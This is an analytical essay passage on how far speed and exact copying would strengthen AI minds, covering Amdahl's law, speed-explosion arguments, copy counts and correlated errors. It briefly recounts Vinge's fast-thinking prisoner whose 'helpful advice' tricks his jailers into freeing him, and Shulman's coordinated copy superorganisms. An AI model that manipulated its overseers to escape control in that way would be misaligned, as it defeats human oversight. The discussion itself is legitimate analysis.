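In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, bases an objection on this kind of gap. He correctly points out that all computers are equivalent only if we ignore time and memory. But it doesn't follow, as he claims, that only something very like brain tissue could think like a human in real time. A chip only needs to be fast enough, and estimates of the computing power a mind needs vary too widely for anyone to say that chips are too slow.

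### How fast language models write

Most of those 200,000 ticks are spent moving data. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. A model that uses all of its 100 billion weights, at 16 bits each, has to read 200 gigabytes per token, or 20 terabytes a second at 100 tokens a second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so the model needs at least six of them to run at that speed. Operators usually serve many users together, because one fetch of the weights can then produce a token for each user. This makes tokens much cheaper, but each user gets them more slowly.

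Building a model's weights into the chip can make it run faster. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip from the startup Taalas with a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, wired into it at the factory. It reportedly generates about 10,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as ordinary AI chips running the same model. Large commercial models have typically generated between tens and a few hundred tokens a second. The table compares these speeds with rough averages for people.

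| | Words a minute | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 40 | 0.9 |
| Person speaking | 150 | 3.3 |
| Person reading silently | 240 | 5.3 |
| Model writing 100 tokens a second | 4,500 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | 450,000 | 10,000 |

At the last of these speeds, a model writes as much text as a 90,000-word book in 12 seconds. The book is unlikely to be good, because a model with 8 billion weights is far less capable than the best models. Output speed is also a poor measure of thinking speed, because many current models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. At 100 tokens a second, a model that needs 30,000 tokens to solve a problem takes five minutes, so a person who solves it in one minute is faster. The only fair test of thinking speed is how long the person and the model each take to finish the same task to the same standard.

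Wright and colleagues note that hard-wiring the weights removes only part of the data traffic, since the chip still has to move the intermediate results it keeps for all the text so far. They propose going further by letting a physical material, such as a block of nanostructured glass, do the whole calculation as light passes through it. They think this could be faster by orders of magnitude, but their case rests on rough calculations and nobody has built such a device at scale. Hard-wired weights also can't be edited, so an operator who uses them to gain the speed described in premise 3 loses much of the advantage described in premise 5.

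### Serial speed, parallel speed and Amdahl's law

Language models read much faster than they write. When a model reads a book, all the words are already there, so the chip can process thousands of them in parallel. When it writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so the model must produce them one at a time, and its pace is limited by the chip's serial speed.

When time is short, serial speed is more valuable to a mind than parallel power. Sotala calculates that a mind with a 10 per cent advantage in speed gains more than a month of extra thinking time every year. Extra parallel power doesn't add thinking time, but he suggests that it could act like a larger working memory, letting the mind follow more trains of thought and consider more in each decision.

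The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a fraction f of the job becomes n times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Amdahl was thinking of programs that run on several processors, but the formula works for any partial speed-up. Suppose a project takes 1,000 days, and the researchers spend 100 of them waiting for physical processes, such as a culture growing or a part arriving. If they think 1,000 times faster, the other 900 days shrink to less than one. The project then takes about 101 days, which is only about 10 times faster. Thinking a million times faster would save less than one more day.

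| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A tenth | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| A hundredth | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| A thousandth | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

*(Each entry is the number of times faster the whole project becomes.)*

Sotala also gives a reply by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Weather forecasters with a better computer still publish a forecast every morning, but with more detail. Similarly, a mind running 1,000 times faster than a person could use those 100 days of waiting to think about what the results might be and what to do next. It would have more than 270 years of its own time for this, though it may not have enough useful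 things to think about to fill them.

### Thought without experiment

Kelly doubts what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and physicists who were 1,000 times smarter would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help only up to a point. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone then has to check against the real thing, at its normal speed, that the omission didn't matter.

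By Amdahl's law, the parts of a task that faster thought can't speed up limit how much faster the whole task can go. Suppose that a new drug takes ten years to develop, seven of them spent waiting for cells, animals and patients to respond. Infinitely fast thought would cut this to seven years, a speed-up of only 1.4 times. Research is also a modest part of economic progress, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which attributes about 10 per cent of productivity growth to private research and development and about half to capital deepening, meaning more equipment for each worker. Much of the research needs laboratories as well as researchers.

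The formula treats the waiting time as fixed, but thought can reduce it. If better-chosen experiments halved the wait, the drug would take three and a half years. AlphaFold 2 did something like this for proteins. It often predicts in minutes a shape that would take months or years to find in the laboratory. Kelly could fairly reply that AlphaFold learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring. His point about simulations is weaker, because leaving things out is often harmless. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring nearly everything about the Moon except its orbit. Nobody yet knows how much a simulation of a human body could safely leave out.

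Kelly accepts that AI can accelerate science, so the disagreement is mainly about how much, which depends heavily on the field. Mathematicians hardly ever have to wait for the physical world. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and if he had worked 1,000 times faster, he would have needed about two and a half days. Drug developers are at the other extreme, because they spend much of their time waiting for physical processes.

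Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives a more general reason why extra thinking eventually stops helping. If an agent speeds up while its surroundings don't, it has longer to reason about each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of its own time. Its decisions become better reasoned but less informed relative to the thought that goes into them. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what an agent can do with limited information. The coin from the discussion of pretraining is an example. After eight heads in ten tosses, the best estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is 75 per cent, and another ten tosses would improve that estimate but further thought won't.

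### The speed explosion

A fast mind might gain most by working on faster computers. Chalmers quotes a short version of this argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, published in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that AIs with human ability take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run on the new computers and think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take only one calendar year, the next take six months, and so on:

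2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each term covers half the remaining gap to 4, so the total never exceeds 4. After ten doublings the AIs think 1,024 times faster than at the start, and the infinitely many remaining doublings take 34 hours in total. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years.

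The idea goes back to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, but his equations count researchers and say nothing about how fast each one thinks. He writes c for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the original human community as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

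dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The first equation means that the community grows as fast as money can buy computing power to run new members. According to the second, a larger community improves computers proportionately faster. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone doubled the computing power per dollar every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17. Together the two equations give

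dc/dt = R + A × (c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, doubling it makes it grow four times as fast, so it reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes about 11 years if a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of a human community. With a tenth of that budget, it still takes only a little over 21 years.

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, writing that an infinity in science usually shows that the equations have stopped being valid. He settled for a community that becomes at least 100 times larger in those 11 years. He also recognised that the model depends on new technologies continually replacing old ones, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes, and admitted that his confidence in those not yet discovered was a matter of faith.

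Manufacturing time alone stops Yudkowsky's series from reaching infinity. Suppose the first two-year cycle consists of 21 months of research, which halves with each doubling in speed, and three months of chip manufacturing, which stays the same. Research takes no more than three and a half years in total, but manufacturing adds three months per doubling. Progress is still extremely fast, with ten doublings taking six years and twenty taking eight and a half, compared with 20 and 40 years at the old rate. If manufacturing takes a full year of each cycle, ten doublings take 12 years, and progress can never be more than twice as fast as at the old rate.

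The series' four-year sum also depends on every doubling needing the same amount of work. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the sum rises to eight years. If each needs twice as much, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years.

Another difficulty is that new computers no longer bring much serial speed. Clock speeds rose about a thousandfold between the 1970s and the early 2000s but have risen slowly since, because faster switching produces more heat than engineers can easily remove. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by about 1.5 times a year for six decades, but most of the recent growth has come from performing more operations at once. Growth of this kind would let the AIs in Yudkowsky's story run more copies of themselves without making each one think twice as fast, which brings the story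 back to Solomonoff's version.

Better software could speed up AI progress without new hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AIs that improved their own software could advance dramatically within months on a fixed stock of computers. It identifies two major obstacles. Fixed hardware limits how many experiments the AIs can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. Hutter finds an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware implausible, even with better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues expect growth in any finite system to slow eventually, following an S-shaped curve, but they don't know at what point. If it slowed only at 1,000 times human speed, that speed would matter far more than the fact that growth had a limit.

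### Faster without being more intelligent

To explore what such an explosion would look like to those involved, Hutter imagines a society of digital minds living in a simulated world. If their computers become 1,000 times faster, the minds and their world speed up together, so nobody inside notices any difference. A simulated day still contains a day's worth of thoughts. The minds see a change only if they look out at the physical world, where people now seem very slow, though no less intelligent.

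Outside observers would see the simulated society speed up until they could no longer follow it. For a while they could record events and replay them slowly, but eventually their recording equipment would fall behind. Hutter suggests that they might then see only noise, since a society that stores information efficiently will compress it, and perfectly compressed data looks random. Neither the observers nor the simulated society would then have witnessed an explosion of intelligence.

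This is a good reason to distinguish speed from intelligence, but it assumes an isolated society. If a faster society designs a vaccine or competes with an outside company, its speed relative to the outside world matters, and outsiders would notice the difference at once. Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, because many algorithms find better answers when they have more time.

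The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) raised a different doubt about speed in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He called a human-level mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman", though he thought it could still be formidable. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would, over some years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. But like Toby Walsh after him, Vinge used a fast-thinking dog to show the limits of speed, and he doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. He thought "strong" superhumanity would require a better mind, perhaps a cleverly rewired one. Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, put the same question to a mailing list while writing a paper on superintelligence, and also asked it about a human brain.

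How much extra thinking time helps depends on the mind using it. Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in seven years, which a dog could not do in the same time. This limit is not much of a problem for the argument from computability, which starts from a mind that roughly matches a person's.

The benefit of speed also depends on how long a mind can stay productive. At a million times human speed, a week contains about 19,000 years of thought, and no human has ever had to stay sane or keep track of a project for anything like that long. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Speed alone also falls well short of Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence. To do 100,000 person-years of expert work within a year, a single expert-level mind would have to run 100,000 times faster than a person and keep track of its work throughout.

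### Slow corporations

AI research is a useful test case because nearly all of its experiments run on computers, but researchers still have to wait for them. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) try to estimate how much AI research would gain from faster researchers by first imagining slower ones. Their three imaginary companies have the same total amount of computing, measured in years of work by one H100 GPU.

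| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median at a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best | All as good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

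NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AIs as good as the best human researchers have taken over, each running 50 times faster than a person. Part of that speedup comes from AIs being able to work around the clock.

Most people would expect SlowCorp's staff to get much less done in their week than NormalCorp's staff do in a year, however many chips SlowCorp has. Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he expects AutomatedCorp to make algorithmic progress at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that slowing researchers down would be disastrous, but that speeding them up would hardly help, has to explain why the benefits of speed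 would level off at the human pace.

Greenblatt considers several explanations. One is that companies may already have the right balance between staff and chips, like a farmer who would lose most of the wheat crop with a hundredth of the water but might gain little from 100 times more. He isn't persuaded, partly because AI research has kept going while its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years, and partly because companies would like researchers who think 50 times faster but can't buy them.

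One commenter on *Slow corporations* argued that the scarce resource is experiments on models close in size to the largest ones, which total computing power doesn't measure. Researchers probably could not have discovered how to train today's reasoning models by experimenting on the small models of 2019, however many experiments they ran. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models, though this would give up roughly four years' worth of progress in algorithms, and that some discoveries made on small models are still used in large ones.

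Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher. It would struggle partly because its methods were designed for far fewer chips per researcher, and it would do better if the field had always had this many. AutomatedCorp wouldn't have the same problem because it has 50 years to adapt its methods. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much of SlowCorp's trouble comes from slow thinking, and nobody has useful intuitions about the fairer version. Others doubted that 200,000 researchers could avoid duplicating each other's work, but that problem has more to do with copying than with speed.

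Amdahl's law gives another check on the guesses. If researchers become 50 times faster and nothing else changes, the whole project speeds up 20 times only if it now spends about 3 per cent of its time waiting. For 10 times, the share is about 8 per cent. Those shares are low for a field in which a large training run takes months, although better and more numerous researchers would make up some of the difference. The thought experiment makes it hard to believe that speed would add almost nothing to AI research, but it gives little reason to prefer an estimate of 20 times to one of 5.

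### Energy and physical limits

If every thought takes a fixed amount of energy, thinking 1,000 times faster takes 1,000 times the power. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Greenblatt and Lifland put a second of human thought at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOPs. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ in a second at 700 watts, so on those estimates matching the brain would take 70 to 700 watts, 3.5 to 35 times what the brain uses. The true figure could be very different, since nobody knows how much computation a mind requires. At the upper estimate, a mind running 1,000 times faster than a person would need 700 kilowatts. Wright and colleagues put the power demand of AI in the world's data centres at 44 gigawatts, enough for about 60,000 such minds.

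Physics allows much greater energy efficiency than this. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP. If one FLOP involves erasing about 1,000 bits, which is only a rough guess, the chip uses more than 200,000 times the minimum. By the same reckoning, a brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second uses nearly 7,000 times the minimum. Landauer's bound applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use even less.

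In the 1960s, the mathematician and biophysicist Hans Bremermann calculated from quantum theory and relativity that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. With the same rough guess about bits per FLOP, a kilogram of present hardware processes around 10¹⁸, about 10³² times less. The limit is of no practical concern to engineers, because reaching it would mean converting the whole kilogram into energy, as much as a 20-megaton bomb releases. Hutter counts such bounds among the reasons why a literal singularity is unlikely, but adds that today's computers are so far below them that the world could change beyond recognition before computers reach those bounds.

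The speed of light and the need to remove heat would set limits much sooner. A mind a million times faster than a brain would need a signal to cross it and return in 10 nanoseconds instead of the brain's 10 milliseconds, so it could be only about 1.5 metres across. Even if it were as efficient as a brain, it would give off 20 megawatts in that space, roughly a tenth as much per cubic metre as the core of a nuclear reactor. With chips like the H100, the heat could be 35 times greater. A mind only 1,000 times faster than a brain could be 1.5 kilometres across, which is larger than most data centres, so neither light nor heat would stop engineers from building one.

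## What does exact copying add?

Premise 4 is that anyone with enough hardware can copy a program exactly, including the contents of its memory. A single mind would have to run enormously fast to do the work of a whole research field, but copying makes it possible to run many instances of that mind at once instead. Any company that can afford to train a large model can also afford to run a great many copies of it. The value of the copies is less certain, because it depends on whether anyone can tell their good answers from their bad ones and on how often they all make the same mistake.

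### What a copy contains

Copying a running language model means copying its weights, its fairly short code and its working state, which consists of the tokens of the session so far and the intermediate results the chip keeps for them. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which a fast data-centre link can send in about 16 seconds. Running a copy costs more than making it, because each copy needs its own share of chips.

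The copy is exact because the hardware is digital. A machine reads a stored bit as a 0 or a 1 even if the voltage is slightly off, so small errors disappear when it writes the bit out again. In analogue copying, errors build up with each generation, as they do in photocopies of photocopies.

A person's knowledge lies largely in the strengths of roughly 100 trillion synapses. Nobody can read them all out, and a complete list would be useless to another brain, whose neurons are connected differently. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, calls digital computation "immortal" in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), because the same model can run on any suitable machine and survives the loss of any one of them. This requires digital computers to use a lot of energy and to be manufactured very precisely. Engineers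 could instead build low-power analogue machines that learn to exploit the quirks of their own hardware, as brains do. Hinton calls such computation "mortal", because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. Another machine could acquire it only by learning to imitate the first one's outputs, which he describes as slow and painful.

So exact copying has a drawback, and designers might choose to do without it. The glass device that Wright and colleagues propose could be mortal in Hinton's sense if each block had small flaws and training came to rely on them.

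Producing another skilled human takes much longer than copying a digital mind. Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 to raise an American child to 18, and many people need further years of training before they can work. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a full-grown copy of the newest edition.

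### How many copies a training run pays for

The cost of training gives a rough lower limit on how many copies the developer can run. A model with N weights needs about 2N FLOPs to produce a token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Training on a token costs about three times as much. The model first makes a prediction, which takes 2N. The computer then works backwards from the error, calculating at each layer both how the weights should change and how the error depends on the layer before, and this takes another 4N. For a training set of D tokens,

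training cost = 6 × N × D

tokens the same computing could generate = (6 × N × D) / (2 × N) = 3 × D

N cancels out, so the size of the model makes no difference. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The same amount of computation could later generate 45 trillion tokens. A digital worker that runs without a break at 10 tokens a second produces about 315 million a year, so 45 trillion tokens amount to about 140,000 worker-years. If the training took three months, the same chips could run about 570,000 of these workers at once.

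Ten tokens a second is slightly faster than human thought, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt puts at 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens a second, in his 2023 forecast *What will GPT 2030 look like*. He calculated about 3,400 worker-years for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020. For a model of 2030, he forecast 1.8 million worker-years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million.

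Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence requires a system to beat 100,000 person-years of expert work within a year. In theory, the chips used for one training run could supply enough thought to meet this standard, but that estimate leaves out a good deal.

The largest omission is the number of tokens a task takes. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person about an hour. At 10 tokens a second, a worker produces only 36,000 in that time. On tasks like these, the 140,000 worker-years therefore fall to between about 5,000 and 50,000. The correction can also raise the estimate, since GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would take.

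The derivation also assumes that chips are equally productive in training and in use, but they are usually less productive in use because fetching data from memory slows down a chip that generates text. Epoch AI assumes that models in use get only 5 to 30 per cent of the arithmetic that their chips could do. The derivation also leaves out the computation needed for reading, which matters when a worker has to read a long document before writing a short answer. But a developer can buy or rent more chips after training, and Steinhardt thinks a determined one might run ten times as many copies.

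Epoch AI's own estimate, from late 2025, starts with the tokens that OpenAI was producing, about 19 trillion a day. Dividing this by the 240,000 tokens that a person thinks in an eight-hour day gives the equivalent of 80 million workers. Dividing it instead by the number of tokens that GPT-5 needs for eight hours' worth of software tasks gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combines the two approaches into a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A third method divides OpenAI's computing power by a guess at the brain's, and gives only about 100,000. The estimates differ mostly because they assume different numbers of tokens, or FLOPs, for a day of human work. None of them means that OpenAI could fill 7 million jobs, because its models can't do everything that those jobs involve.

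Operators can also exchange copies for speed. Steinhardt describes a way of spreading a model over more chips that turns k³ copies into one copy running k² times as fast. With k = 5, 125 copies become one copy running 25 times as fast, so total output falls to a fifth. The exchange is therefore useful when each step of a task depends on the result of the previous one, but not when the task can be split among copies.

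### Pooling what copies learn

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model start with the same weights and each reads a different batch of text. Each copy calculates how its weights should change to predict its batch better. The operator averages the 1,000 sets of changes and applies the average to every copy. The copies are then identical again, and all of them have benefited from all the text. For the simplest training method, the result is exactly the same as if one copy had read every batch before changing its weights, because the average of the separate changes is the change that best reduces the average error. Companies already train their large models this way, across thousands of chips.

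Averaging works because the copies match weight for weight. The five-millionth weight does the same job in every copy, whereas no synapse in one person's brain corresponds to a particular synapse in someone else's. People have to put what they know into words, and speech carries about 40 bits a second. At that rate, conveying a 16-bit change to each of 100 billion weights would take nearly 1,300 years. In his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, Hinton said that digital copies are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information", and gave this as one reason chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

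The bandwidth comparison probably overstates the advantage. Most of the bits in a set of weight changes carry very little knowledge, and neural networks also need a lot of data to learn. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears while growing up. If a model has to read 100,000 times as much as a person to know thousands of times as much, a large part of what it gains from sharing only makes up for inefficient learning.

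The number of copies that can usefully learn at once is also limited. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the best change to the weights, and averaging n batches reduces the noise by a factor of the square root of n. Once the noise is small, further copies add almost nothing, because the model still has to take its learning steps one after another. Steinhardt thinks a million copies could learn in parallel with little waste, and calculates that they would get through about 2,500 human years of experience in a day.

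So far this happens mostly in training. Developers generally don't change a model's weights after release, so the copies that talk to users don't learn from each other's conversations as they happen. They can exchange text, and one system can replay a record of another's experience, but Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else isn't always enough to learn how to make decisions. Suppose a doctor's records show which patients got a drug but not the scans she looked at first. A system that learns from the records might conclude that the drug works for everybody, when she gave it only to the patients whose scans showed it would help.

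### Saved states and experiments on copies

Human productivity varies a great deal over a day. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how an operator could exploit this in an uploaded mind. The operator saves the upload's state at regular intervals and finds the saved state in which it worked best. For each short job, the operator starts a fresh copy from that state and deletes it when the job is done. Shulman guesses that this would multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the operator lets one copy learn the background, saves it again, and divides the rest of the work among copies of the informed version.

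Language models don't get tired, but they tend to become less reliable in very long sessions, so their operators start new sessions from a saved state. For example, a model can read a long contract once, and a hundred sessions can then start from the state saved after that reading, each with a different question.

Saved states are much more useful if someone can check the work along the way. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a copy gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. It will complete the whole task without a mistake about once in 38,000 tries. But if a test after every step shows whether the step was right, the operator can return to the last good state and retry only that step. The task then takes about 111 single-step attempts, which one copy could do alone.

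Copies also make good experimental subjects. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses the example of meditation in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021). Psychologists testing whether meditation helps have to recruit many volunteers because people differ so much to begin with. A digital person could compare two copies of themselves that started out identical, one that meditated for several years and one that didn't. The result would apply to that person, though it might not apply to anyone else. Shulman imagines a larger experiment in which an operator gives thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, tests them all, and makes the next generation from the best.

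When an operator picks the best of many copies, the winner may only have been lucky. If 1,000 copies are equally good and the test is a little noisy, the top scorer will still be more than three standard deviations above the average. The operator therefore has to test the winner again before concluding that its education was better. Sotala adds that some changes might do harm that only shows up much later, which no short test would catch. If the copies are conscious, deleting nearly all of them after each experiment also raises a moral problem.

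### Copied workers and loyal copies

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how copying would affect a labour market. His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. A copy would start with all her training but none of her possessions. If it could earn enough to pay back a loan for its hardware and still find life worth living, she would agree to make it. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so the number of lawyers rises and their wages fall until another copy would no longer find the work worthwhile. By then, copies of whichever lawyer accepts the lowest wage may hold a large share of the jobs in contract law.

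Only a few people have to be willing to be copied, because each can be copied any number of times. Training becomes a fixed cost, as it is for software, because one education serves every copy. Hanson expected some difficulty with jobs that people can learn only by working alongside colleagues. He also thought that many copies of one person might do badly in creative trades because they would think too much alike.

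The pressure he described already shows in the costs of today's language models, although they aren't uploads and aren't paid wages. Epoch AI puts the cost of an hour of debugging at $50 to $100 for a software engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5, where GPT-5 can do the job.

Cheap workers form a powerful group only if they cooperate, and Shulman argues that copies could cooperate far better than people. He defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads, each willing to sacrifice itself for the group's aims. Its members would accept deletion whenever a fresh copy could do more with the same hardware. They could also agree to return to a saved state before their experiences changed their values, so a billion of them could staff an organisation and keep the same goals. Shulman expects competition to favour these groups. If wages fall to the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage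 would let one family of copies outbid the others for the machines they all need to survive.

Identical motives don't guarantee cooperation, though. Two copies of a man who wants to live in his own house with his own wife will quarrel because they both want the same house and the same wife. Shulman's argument requires copies whose aims don't refer to themselves in particular, or who are willing to treat the other copies as themselves. He thinks some people already have such attitudes and that operators would choose those people to upload. Sotala is more doubtful about uploads in general, and suggests that a large population of copies who got on no better than ordinary humans might even be at a disadvantage.

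### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and hope that one solves it. If each copy succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one copy succeeds | 10 copies | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
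|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copies can therefore substitute for a better mind on problems that a single copy would occasionally solve, although more copies are needed as p falls. Adding copies doesn't help with a problem that is entirely beyond them.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys*. One of their tests was SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real faults in published software that a program has to repair, with automatic tests to judge each repair. An open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 15.9 per cent of the problems with one attempt each. With 250 attempts at each problem, it found at least one working repair for 56 per cent of them. The best system at the time, which used stronger models, solved 43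 per cent in a single attempt. These models are now well out of date, but the result showed that a weaker model can solve more problems than stronger ones if it makes many more attempts.

It also depended on the benchmark's tests to pick out the working repair, and a programmer with a new fault may have no such test. Brown and colleagues studied this difficulty using competition mathematics. When they raised the number of attempts by a small Llama model from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from about 83 to 98 per cent. But when they had to choose one answer without knowing which was right, by taking a vote or asking another model to grade the attempts, the best method improved only from about 40.5 to 41.4 per cent, even though a correct answer was usually among the attempts.

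Voting stops helping because extra votes only make the majority more likely to choose the answer that each copy tends to give, whether or not it is correct. For example, when a question has two possible answers and each copy is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 101 copies is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each copy is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

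### Why copies differ, and why they don't differ enough

Identical copies can give different answers to the same question, which is why repeated attempts can help. The answers differ mainly because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two answers can diverge after a single early difference.

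Operators can turn this randomness off by always taking the most probable token, but outputs may still vary. Computers round numbers off as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of the total. On many systems, the order depends on how many other users the chip is serving. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the last digit can affect which one the model picks. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab gave the large open model Qwen3 the same request 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software to add numbers in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were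 the same. An exact copy of a model will therefore repeat the original's behaviour exactly, but only if its operator turns the randomness off and fixes the order of the additions.

Variety of this sort is often shallow. For example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are not independent answers to the question of where Feynman was born. The formula for repeated attempts requires the attempts to be independent, but copies with identical weights have the same blind spots.

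Suppose a model solves 5 per cent of a set of problems on the first try. If every attempt at every problem had the same 5 per cent chance of success, 100 copies would solve more than 99 per cent of the set. But the model might instead have a 25 per cent chance on a fifth of the problems and no chance on the others. Its average would still be 5 per cent, but 100 copies would solve only that fifth, and adding more copies would not raise the total.

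Shared errors do similar damage when copies estimate a quantity and the operator averages their answers. If each estimate has variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average of n estimates = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The variance never falls below ρσ², however large n becomes. A million copies are no better than two independent minds if the correlation is 0.5, and no better than ten if it is 0.1.

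Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one widely used set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

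Open-ended writing is just as uniform. In an experiment in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and nearly all of the 1,250 answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Hanson feared this uniformity in his families of copies. It is a serious weakness in any plan to replace a research community with copies of one mind because, as Hall argued, the community's strength is that it can try many different biases. An operator can restore some of that variety by giving copies different instructions, tools or reading, and perhaps more by training them differently, though the operator can then no longer simply average their weight changes.

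### Teams of agents

Copies can also divide a problem among themselves. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a research system in which one agent plans a search and gives parts of it to other agents, which work at the same time. On the company's internal test, the system did 90 per cent better than a single agent, but it also used many more tokens. Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained about 80 per cent of the variation in performance on a public test of web searching, so part of the gain may have come from doing more work rather than from dividing it.

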